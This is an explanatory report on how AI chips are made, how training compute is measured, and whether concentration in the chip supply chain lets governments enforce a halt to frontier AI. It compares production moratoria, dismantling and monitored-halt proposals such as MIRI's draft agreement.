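# Whether the concentrated AI chip supply chain still makes a halt to frontier AI possible

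## How an AI chip is made and how computing is measured

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models in data centres. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and its successor Blackwell, Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, need tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, and only a handful of manufacturers can produce them. Some people who consider further AI development dangerous therefore conclude that governments could still bring about a halt, meaning an enforced stop to training AI models more capable than today's in every country that could do it. Judging that claim requires knowing how firms make the chips and how to calculate what a given number of them can do.

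### From design to data centre

Production begins with a design, and Nvidia is the leading designer. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, at firms with tens of thousands of employees, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Engineers set the requirements, write an abstract model of the circuit's logic, and use specialised software to turn that model into a physical blueprint in the form of computer files. They design for one manufacturing process, following the factory's technical rules, so a finished design does not move easily to another factory.

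Nvidia then sends the files to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the foundry for nearly all leading AI chips, including those of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI.

Lithography transfers the circuit pattern to the silicon in a process similar to photographic printing. Specialists first put the design on photomasks, which work like stencils. The foundry coats a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon usually 300 millimetres across, with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects the pattern onto it. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, and chemicals or plasma then etch away the material underneath. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. freeCodeCamp's *How AI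 Chips Are Made* describes how an EUV machine bounces 13.5-nanometre light off extremely flat mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds these machines, and one can weigh 165 tons.

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography is the older technique, and it prints coarser patterns. ASML makes DUV machines too, but so does Nikon in Japan, as Lin, in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, points out. A foundry without EUV can still get fine features out of DUV machines by multipatterning, i.e. by building up a single layer from several exposures. SMIC, China's leading foundry, works this way and has produced chips of the 7-nanometre class. The cost, as Epoch AI explains in an analysis of Huawei's chips, is slower output, more expense and a greater risk that something goes wrong. (A label such as "7 nanometres" now names a generation of manufacturing technology. It no longer corresponds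 to the size of any feature on the chip.)

Lithography is one stage in a repeated cycle. TSMC's plants deposit a layer of material, pattern it, etch it, clean it and start again, over hundreds of steps, building first the transistors and then the metal wiring that connects them. Much of the equipment for depositing and etching comes from Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. A speck of contamination can ruin a chip, and larger chips are more likely to be contaminated, so manufacturers closely track their yield, the percentage of chips without defects. TSMC's plant near Phoenix, Arizona, uses ASML's EUV tools to print the most complex circuitry of Nvidia's Blackwell B300, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC gives an ultra-rare video look inside its fabs*.

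TSMC cuts the finished wafer into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. A logic die needs a fast supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of several memory dies stacked vertically, with electrical connections running through the silicon. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that HBM made up about two-thirds of AI chip component costs by the end of 2025, up from roughly half at the start of 2024.

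Advanced packaging joins the logic die to the memory. In TSMC's method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), the logic die and the memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. A single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, but CoWoS can put more than one in a package. Nvidia's Blackwell combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of memory. "Chip" can therefore mean either a die or the whole package, and counts differ depending on which is meant. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of six million Blackwell GPUs in October 2025, he was counting dies, as Epoch AI notes, and the number of packages was three million. Counts of AI chips normally refer to the package.

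In modelling Huawei's output, Epoch AI assumes five months between the start of work on a memory wafer and the finished chip. If the delay is similar elsewhere, an order to stop making wafers would leave several months' worth of chips already in production.

The packaged chips then go into servers. Nvidia assembles some of these itself, but companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell many of them. A typical H100 server holds eight chips. Blackwell chips mostly ship in racks of 72. Each rack is a cabinet a little over two metres tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. The servers are installed in data centres, whose main operators include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Epoch AI listed an Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle as the largest known in mid-2026, with about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and capital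 costs of $35 billion.

### Why chips are easier to control than algorithms or data

Developers need data, algorithms (the code and methods that turn data into a model) and computing power, or "compute", to create an AI model. Much of the case for regulating AI through its hardware rests on a comparison of these inputs in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), written by a group from OpenAI, several universities and policy institutes. The paper rates compute highly on all four properties that help a regulator: an outsider can detect it, its holder can exclude others from it, anyone can measure it, and few firms supply it. Data and algorithms do not score highly on any of the four.

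Chips differ from algorithms because they are physical objects. Anyone who has downloaded a published algorithm can copy it at almost no cost, and withdrawing the original doesn't remove the copies. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A chip has a fixed capacity, so any capacity one user occupies is unavailable to others, and whoever possesses the chip can shut everyone else out by disconnecting it.

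Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, have sold for about $25,000 each on average, according to figures Huang gave in 2025, and training a frontier model takes many of them. Grunewald and Phenicie cite reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 of Nvidia's earlier A100 chips. That many chips need a large power supply and a lot of cooling equipment. The cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* shows it plainly visible in satellite images. Because AI chips are specialised, a regulator can also leave most of the world's computers alone. Phone processors, for example, lack the fast connections that the most powerful models require. However, Sastry and colleagues warn that gaming chips may become powerful enough to serve the purposes that controls on data-centre chips are meant to block.

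They also concede that an operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial building, though they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. They acknowledge that finding the building does not reveal what its computers are doing, and that a developer who could spread training over many small sites would be harder to detect.

A trained model is a file that a thief can copy, and running one copy takes relatively little hardware. A halt that relies on controlling chips would therefore do much more to prevent new models than to contain existing ones. Part of the supply chain is also information. Lin observes that design software and intellectual property are easier to transfer than physical equipment, and that American dominance in both has not stopped China and other countries from designing their own chips. Restricting factories and their machines therefore seems to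 give a government more control than restricting designs does.

### Training, inference and the units of computing

Training is how a model learns from a large body of data. Inference is the use of the finished model, e.g. to answer a question or write code. One training run takes far more computation than one answer, but popular models answer so many requests that inference already accounted for most AI computing when Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024. Some chips suit one task better than the other. Huawei, for instance, built a version of its Ascend 950 for the stage of inference in which a model reads its prompt. But Nvidia's and Google's main chips do both, so if a halt stopped training but allowed inference, a great deal of the hardware still running could be switched back to training by its owners.

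The basic unit of computing is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where raising the exponent by one means ten times the work. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

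A chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, and developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. The speeds of two chips are comparable only if they are measured in the same number format.

Analysts add up chips of different kinds by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The New Carlisle data centre has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents.

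The measure compares specifications on paper, and Epoch AI itself calls it an imperfect proxy. It ignores memory, networking and software, each of which can make a large difference:

- Nvidia's H200 is mainly an H100 with more memory, 141 gigabytes against 80, yet the two count as practically the same.
- In Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to its neighbours but only 100 to chips outside the rack. A pile of unconnected chips would have the same total in H100-equivalents as a well-built cluster, and could not train a frontier model.
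- When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent its own engineers to help. They could not complete a training run, Epoch AI reports, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

Chips' rated and actual performance differ so much in inference that Epoch AI has started a separate index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Capacity for running AI agents, models that work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). H100-equivalents are still the best common unit for adding up the world's chips, but they probably overstate the performance of Huawei's chips, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

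### How long a training run takes

One formula connects the size of a training run to the hardware:

> training time = total FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of peak achieved)

The last term is needed because no cluster reaches its rated speed. Chips sit idle while waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and this idle time tends to increase as a cluster grows. The example below sets this term at 40%.

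A training run of 10^27 FLOP, about twice the size of Grok 4's, would take about 290 days on 100,000 H100s. Each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, so at 40% utilization they would together perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and finish the run in 10^27 / (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds. A run of 10^24 FLOP on 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary servers, would take about five years, or 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, at 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

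The two clusters look very different to an inspector. At $25,000 a chip, the chips alone cost $2.5 billion for the large cluster and $400,000 for the small one. Sastry and colleagues use a figure of 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip H100 server. At that rate, the large cluster needs about 128 megawatts before cooling, while the small one needs about 20 kilowatts, no more than two racks of ordinary office computing.

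These times are estimates that change in proportion to the assumptions. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve both, and a cluster that reached only 20% of peak would take twice as long. The formula also doesn't account for whether the hardware could run the training at all. Epoch AI uses the same kind of calculation to estimate that training Grok 4 on a 2024 iPad Pro would take about 400,000 years, but adds that the iPad would probably not have enough memory. The total FLOP needed to train a given model also falls as algorithmic efficiency improves, meaning that developers get more capability out of the same amount of training compute. A model that once took 10^25 FLOP may come to need only 10^24, which would bring it within reach of the 16 chips.

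## The argument that a halt is still possible because few firms make the chips

### From Moore's law to frontier AI

Proposals to restrain AI through its hardware predate today's frontier models. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote *Slowing Moore's Law* mostly in 2012. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, which for decades made computing steadily cheaper. Gwern argued that governments could slow this progress because it depended on factories that were becoming fewer and more expensive. A new plant cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and about $5 billion in 2010. Twenty manufacturers could make the 130-nanometre generation of chips, but only five could make the later 22- and 20-nanometre generations.

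Gwern thought the economies of scale in chipmaking were too large for regulation to scatter the industry into smaller factories, and that a scattered industry would make progress more slowly, which is what the regulators would want anyway. The essay lists accidents to show how fragile chipmaking is. In December 2010 a dip in the power supply lasting about 0.07 seconds stopped a Toshiba memory plant and cut that quarter's world output of flash memory by about 7.5%. After floods in Thailand in 2011, the storage company Backblaze waited two years for hard-drive prices to return to their earlier low. These accidents are weak evidence about what would happen if governments closed the factories and meant to keep them closed, because the firms were rebuilding as fast as they could and production came back.

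Gwern thinks only states could impose a halt. Terrorists could at most delay the industry by a few years while it rebuilt elsewhere. A chip factory would be hard to hide, since it can draw 60 megawatts and needs large amounts of purified water. Heroin, by contrast, comes from small laboratories using a process more than a century old. Gwern also finds some encouragement in the history of nuclear weapons, which experts in the 1940s expected to spread everywhere but which few countries have.

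But Gwern did not expect governments to use this power. The United States had declined to attack the Soviet nuclear programme when it alone had the bomb and had better reasons to strike, so an attack on chip factories to delay AI seemed out of the question. Gwern also thought China was very unlikely to agree to such a plan. Between 2009 and 2012, Anthony Berglas had independently proposed a moratorium on faster computers, but he later stopped believing that restricting hardware could work.

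The essay's main concern was whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer. AI designed from scratch might need far less hardware if somebody found the right algorithms, so slower chips could have made that kind of AI more likely to arrive before emulation. People began applying the argument to AI when developers found that models kept improving when trained with more computing power.

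In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. An open letter had just asked for a six-month pause, which he considered far too little. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the large clusters, track every AI chip sold, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. They would also cap the computing allowed for a training run and lower the cap as algorithms improved. Yudkowsky went further than Gwern, who had asked only whether governments could slow the making of better chips, because he argued that they should act and that they should also control the chips already in use.

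The campaign group PauseAI has made this argument publicly, focusing on chokepoints, which are steps in chipmaking with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can stop every later step. Its page *The Feasibility of a Pause* names three monopolies, ASML, TSMC and Nvidia. *Building the Pause Button* covers the supply chain from Zeiss's optics to the memory makers and is more guarded, admitting that no "Pause Button" exists yet and that SMIC is catching up. The two pages also disagree about who has to act. The first says a ban in the United States alone, or even in California, would be enough to pause cutting-edge models, because everyone else is far behind. In the second, PauseAI does not expect any single country to manage a pause, since a country that slowed down would fall behind the others.

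Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposed hard caps on the computing used to train and run AI, and argued that governments could enforce them because only a handful of companies make the hardware. He wrote that the political and social will was missing.

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the fullest statement of the argument. They describe stopping the production of new AI chips as simple. Inspectors would need to watch only a small number of key suppliers to rule out a secret supply chain, and they estimate that even an advanced country would need over a decade to copy the existing one. Factories could keep making phone chips under supervision. Besides controlling chips, they want governments to outlaw research that makes AI algorithms more efficient,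 which they think only hundreds or low thousands of people may be able to do. They call all of this a first draft that nobody should treat as authoritative.

In November 2025 a blogger argued that the European Union could block AI progress by itself. ASML and Zeiss are both in the EU, which could forbid the export of EUV machines and the optics inside them. The blogger accepted that existing machines would keep running for a while, but did not know how much they depend on ASML's staff for repairs, which would affect how long they last. An export ban would stop the chip industry from expanding, but TSMC could keep making chips until its current machines wore out, and chips already in data centres would still work. The EU could probably slow AI development this way, but a halt would require further measures.

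### The case for dismantling the supply chain

*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (Krueger, 2026) went further than any of these by proposing to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher, published the post on 2 April 2026 in response to a documentary that presented a choice between locking AI down, which would mean mass surveillance, and letting it develop unchecked. He offered his proposal as a third option.

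The argument relies on how few firms make the chips. The main companies in the supply chain are in the United States or allied countries, and Samsung and Intel are perhaps a few years behind TSMC. Krueger argues that TSMC's lead is likely to last because no individual employee knows the whole process of making the chips, which has made Chinese industrial espionage less effective than in other industries. Governments could buy out the companies and pay well over the market price for chips missing from official records. They might have to monitor people who had worked in the industry, in case they secretly started again, but they wouldn't have to monitor the general public. In Krueger's view, consumers would lose little except AI, since phones and laptops have hardly improved lately.

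A reader asked whether Krueger's proposal meant closing TSMC entirely, and the post does not settle this. TSMC also makes phone and laptop processors, so closing it would cost much more than Krueger suggests. Keeping it open would require inspectors to make sure it never resumes making AI chips. The proposal also depends on a serious international commitment with ways for countries to check on one another. Krueger considers the United States the main obstacle because it is ahead and racing hardest.

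### The premises

Put together, these writings support an argument with five premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can train a frontier model without a very large number of specialised chips.
2. Only a few firms can make those chips and the machines that production requires.
3. A few governments have power over those firms.
4. Governments could find most of the chips that already exist.
5. Gains in algorithmic efficiency will not soon make large numbers of chips unnecessary.
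6. A halt therefore remains an option for those governments.

The monopolies that campaigners usually emphasize affect only the supply of new chips. If governments closed every chip factory tomorrow, the owners of existing clusters could keep training with the chips they already have. The argument therefore depends on inspectors being able to find existing chips, and on training continuing to require more chips than anyone could hide. If either premise is false, a halt would not be possible even if ASML, TSMC and Nvidia kept their positions for another twenty years.

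In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander argues that frontier training needs specialised chips. The largest successful training run across scattered sites reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. Alexander cites an estimate that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

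Few people dispute that chip manufacturing is concentrated today. From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a newsletter piece by an opponent of AI regulation, accepts that hardware is easy to restrict and software is not. The piece draws on the paper by Sastry and colleagues but disagrees with that paper's supporters about whether governments should use the opportunity. Whether the governments involved would cooperate is more open to dispute. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have interests of their own and would bargain for security guarantees, exemptions and a share of the profits. A plan that needs all of them gives each one a veto.

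Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement relies mainly on electricity use to find existing chips. The diesel generators in the Cheyenne Mountain bunker complex in Colorado could probably power about 10,000 advanced chips, and running them continuously would use about one tanker of fuel a day. A cluster of 200,000 chips would need twenty tankers a day, which somebody would notice. In the supplement, this argument holds as long as a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000 chips.

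People who want AI development slowed disagree about whether more efficient algorithms would undermine limits on chips. When the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, announced its plan for an agreement between the United States and China, one commenter objected that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm good enough to make modest hardware dangerous. Another replied that around 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having large amounts of computing power, in which case restricting chips would also slow that progress. If the first commenter is right, controls on large data centres could stop mattering even if they were perfectly enforced.

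### What the conclusion leaves open

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a halt could be a bad idea even if it is possible. Its author played a leading part in advising the US government on chip export controls. AI chips are harder to control without surveillance than uranium, to which advocates often compare them. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and a government can control the fuel without monitoring people who use electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, and the author spent months looking for a technical way to block only the dangerous ones without invading everybody's privacy, but found none. Whoever ran the controls would also hold enormous power and might never give it up.

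Alexander answers that the rules would resemble those for Xanax. Factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and the chip industry would go from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th. Nobody would need a licence for a phone or a laptop. Alexander does concede that a ban on training new models that anyone can download would really restrict freedom. But these rules are part of a plan to continue AI development slowly, and a halt would probably need stricter ones.

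Even if the argument is right, a halt might not last. Alexander defends the AI Futures Project's plan, and Friedman reports that the project itself estimates a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

### Three senses of "possible"

Much of the disagreement is over what "possible" means. A halt is technically possible if governments have the means to stop frontier AI training. Whether leaders could achieve one if they wanted to is a harder question, because they would also have to agree on terms, pass laws and maintain the agreement. Whether a halt is likely depends on what leaders actually want.

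Many advocates distinguish whether a halt is possible from whether it is likely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) believe that MIRI's draft agreement would be "technically sufficient" if governments implemented it today, but they say the political will does not exist. The AI Futures Project calls its own plan, *AI 2040*, "a recommendation, not a prediction", and according to Friedman, the people who wrote it give it only a 3–15% chance of happening. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, argued in Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is still good to recommend a good plan, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

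Friedman grants that chip factories and large data centres are easier to observe than ordinary software development, but he objects that being able to check an agreement gives nobody a reason to keep it. The terms that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, adds that China is behind and therefore gains by slowing everyone else while it speeds up. Both objections concern what leaders would accept. Pointing to monopolies in the chip supply chain doesn't answer them, but they also don't show that governments lack the means to enforce a halt. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that the supply chain gives governments significant leverage, but that serious barriers would remain even if the political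 will appeared.

People also differ about who would halt. The participants in a 2023 debate, summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what a "pause" was or whether it was possible. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten has since insisted that no credible voice wants one country to pause alone. But PauseAI has claimed that a ban in the United States would be enough, which helps explain why critics keep arguing against a one-country pause.

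### An option that is expiring

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a halt to remain possible. They write in their supplement that governments could still stop superintelligence, "but it gets harder every month." Manufacturers keep adding to the stock of chips, better algorithms reduce the number a dangerous model needs, and AI systems that can do AI research would be easy to copy. They therefore want even governments that are not yet convinced of the danger to start tracking chips now. Krueger also expects dismantling to become less effective, because chipmaking technology spreads and any round-up would miss some chips. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a sceptical forum post, argues that it is already too late if powerful AI is coming soon, though its author conceded in an addendum that export controls probably would matter.

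The supplement's confidence about finding data centres is based on the algorithms of August 2025, so its premises need to be checked against later evidence. The discussion below starts with what a halt would have to do, because stopping chip production and monitoring existing chips depend on different premises. It then covers the concentration of the supply chain, China's progress towards its own, smuggled chips, the existing stock and the effect of better algorithms. It ends with governments' willingness to act, which matters only if they still have the means to impose a halt.

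## What a halt would have to do: stop production, monitor chips or dismantle them

Whether a halt is possible depends partly on how governments would impose it. They could stop companies from making new AI chips. They could let companies keep making and using chips while inspectors check that nobody trains a prohibited model. Or they could close the factories and also collect the existing chips. These plans rely on different chokepoints, and they give other countries very different amounts of time to react if somebody cheats.

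Breakout time is the usual term for how long a state that abandons a halt would need to train a prohibited model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists it as an open research question, because the answer varies with the data centres a state already has and the controls built into its chips.

### Ending the production of new chips

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), all of MIRI, call this plan a chip production moratorium. It makes the most direct use of the concentrated supply chain, since governments would have to watch only dozens of advanced factories and the suppliers of equipment such as ASML's EUV machines. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to rival states using satellite images and electricity use to check that a factory has closed. They rate inspections of working factories as less ready,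 which matters if TSMC keeps making phone processors. They think one country might even impose the moratorium alone as a last resort.

But existing chips would keep running. At the 40% utilization assumed earlier, the New Carlisle data centre could complete a training run twice the size of Grok 4's in about six weeks. A moratorium alone would therefore only slow AI development.

Barnett and colleagues argue that a moratorium could still delay dangerous AI by decades, and that controls on existing chips and on research would help but might not be necessary. Their argument assumes that nobody has yet built the hardware that dangerous AI requires. In July 2025 they expected the world's AI computing capacity to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so this assumption becomes harder to defend each year that chip production continues. The short life of AI chips, typically only a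 few years, helps the plan, because the stock would eventually shrink without replacements.

A government that changed its mind could reopen factories that had only been left idle. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant upgrade to an existing chip factory takes about two years, and restarting an idle plant might take less. The main drawback of a moratorium is that it would also prevent harmless uses of new chips, such as running today's models for more people.

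### Removing the chips and the factories

Krueger's plan to dismantle the supply chain uses the same chokepoints and adds one further upstream, the Spruce Pine mining district in North Carolina, which he names as the main source of high-quality silicon for chips. It also requires governments to find the chips that already exist, which is much harder than closing factories. Krueger thinks a reliable round-up might have to include older hardware, and that the older the hardware, the harder this gets. Large AI services would stop along with training, but phones and laptops would keep working, except perhaps the newest ones.

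Dismantling offers by far the longest breakout time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence, and others could intervene long before it finished. This estimate holds only if governments round up nearly all the chips. A state that hid 100,000 H100s could still carry out the 290-day training run described earlier.

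### Letting chips exist under monitoring

A monitored halt preserves the most uses of AI, because data centres keep running existing models and factories keep making chips. But it also has the shortest breakout time, because everything needed for a prohibited training run is already in place. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site the size of New Carlisle, the site's operators could exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft agreement in about an hour. Training a model well beyond today's would take them weeks or months.

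Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips to gain time but decided that the benefit did not clearly outweigh the drawbacks. They rely instead on other countries noticing a violation and acting quickly. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, during which the others may act to ensure that it does not keep the means to build superintelligence. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months, roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to put up a frontier data centre. A notice period does not address secret violations.

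Breakout time also shrinks during a monitored halt if factories keep adding chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that have both paused, one six months behind the other. In the model, compute doubles every six months during the pause and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so after two years the countries have 16 times as much compute and can do research four times as fast. The country that is behind needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it starts cheating on the first day, but only 5.7 months if it starts after two years.

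The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating once catching up takes less than 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. Gan describes the example's figures as illustrative, and different assumptions would change the time limits a lot. Whatever the exact figures, a monitored halt that allows unlimited chip production gets easier to break every year.

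### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is a detailed plan for a monitored halt. It puts the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body under the council keeps the registers, coordinates inspections and proposes changes to the limits. Other countries join later. Taiwan's status is awkward, since TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips there. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear power, under which Taiwan accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

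Under the draft's training rules, a developer planning a run of more than 10^22 FLOP must first show the technical body the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download many of these models, so governments could not stop people from using them, but could stop large modifications.

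Governments enforce these limits through the hardware. Within 120 days, each country has to locate every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, register it and bring it into a monitored facility. Very few private individuals own that many chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain in private hands, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 to fit the training limits. They calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. (The five years given earlier for the same run assumed 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization. They assume 8-bit numbers and 50%.)

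Inspectors track new chips from the production of memory and logic dies to installation in a registered data centre. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. Equipment sales between members also need the council's consent, because a country could join, build its own supply chain and then leave. The council may also cap the number of AI chips made each year, allowing for replacements and modest growth. This clause addresses the problem in Gan's model, but it is optional.

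At registered data centres, inspectors continuously monitor what the chips are doing, and operators must switch off any chips whose use nobody can verify. If a member suspects a secret site elsewhere, it can request a challenge inspection, and the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Each country must accept up to 20 a year. But the council must approve every challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. Both would still have their satellites and intelligence agencies, and the technical body must share everything it learns with them.

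The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, training spread over many sites, better AI chips and better ways of making them, because these would let developers get around the limits on hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, few enough that governments might interview and keep track of many of them. If a country breaks the rules, the others can impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use sabotage or military force.

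Scher and colleagues judged that all this would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", meaning with the technology of 2025. They set the 10^24 limit below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous, given the algorithms of that time. They warn that later progress could undo the plan, for instance if developers find ways to make models much more capable without large training runs. If a model could automate AI research, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. In August 2025 it was not obvious to them that any model could do this. They thought monitoring would become harder as models improved, and perhaps impossible. A government adopting the draft now would have to reassess whether it is sufficient.

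### How low the limit would be

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author who belongs to PauseAI, discusses the group's idea of a "pause button" at greater length. It cites 10^25 FLOP as a typical initial ceiling in regulatory proposals, ten times MIRI's limit. The table compares these numbers with existing law and existing models.

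| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft: monitoring and approval required above this |
| 10^23 | MIRI draft: ban on further training of older models above this |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft: ban on all training above this |
| 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act: extra obligations above this; ceiling cited by Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 |

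A lower limit leaves more room for algorithms to improve before permitted models become dangerous, but inspectors have to look for smaller clusters. To ensure that an illegal run would take at least two years, they would have to find every cluster of more than 16 H100s under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but only those of more than about 160 under a limit of 10^25. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, so the choice of limit could determine whether inspectors can enforce it.

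Other plans rely less on a single compute limit. Aguirre would back up hard caps on compute with mechanisms in the chips and greater legal liability for AI systems that are autonomous, general and intelligent. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2024), as Barnett and colleagues describe it, proposes to prevent superintelligence for two decades by licensing developers according to the compute they use and prohibiting dangerous capabilities such as AI self-improvement. A ban on capabilities could cover a dangerous model that needed little compute. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to regulate capabilities, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

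Finke notes that any fixed compute limit allows more capable models as algorithms and training data improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the limit, using tests that show when a model has matched earlier performance with less compute. MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, but these changes lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve them.

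### Checking what the chips are doing

In a monitored halt, inspectors must be able to tell whether a chip is running an old model or training a new one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they were to use in April 2026. Governments could already inspect data centres, meter their electricity, require developers to report large training runs and examine cloud companies' billing records. Software can also recognise AI training from a computer's power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests with cooperative operators. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work.

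A register of chips and a way to check their location could follow fairly soon. To check location, a trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. A few dozen servers might be enough, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million over several years.

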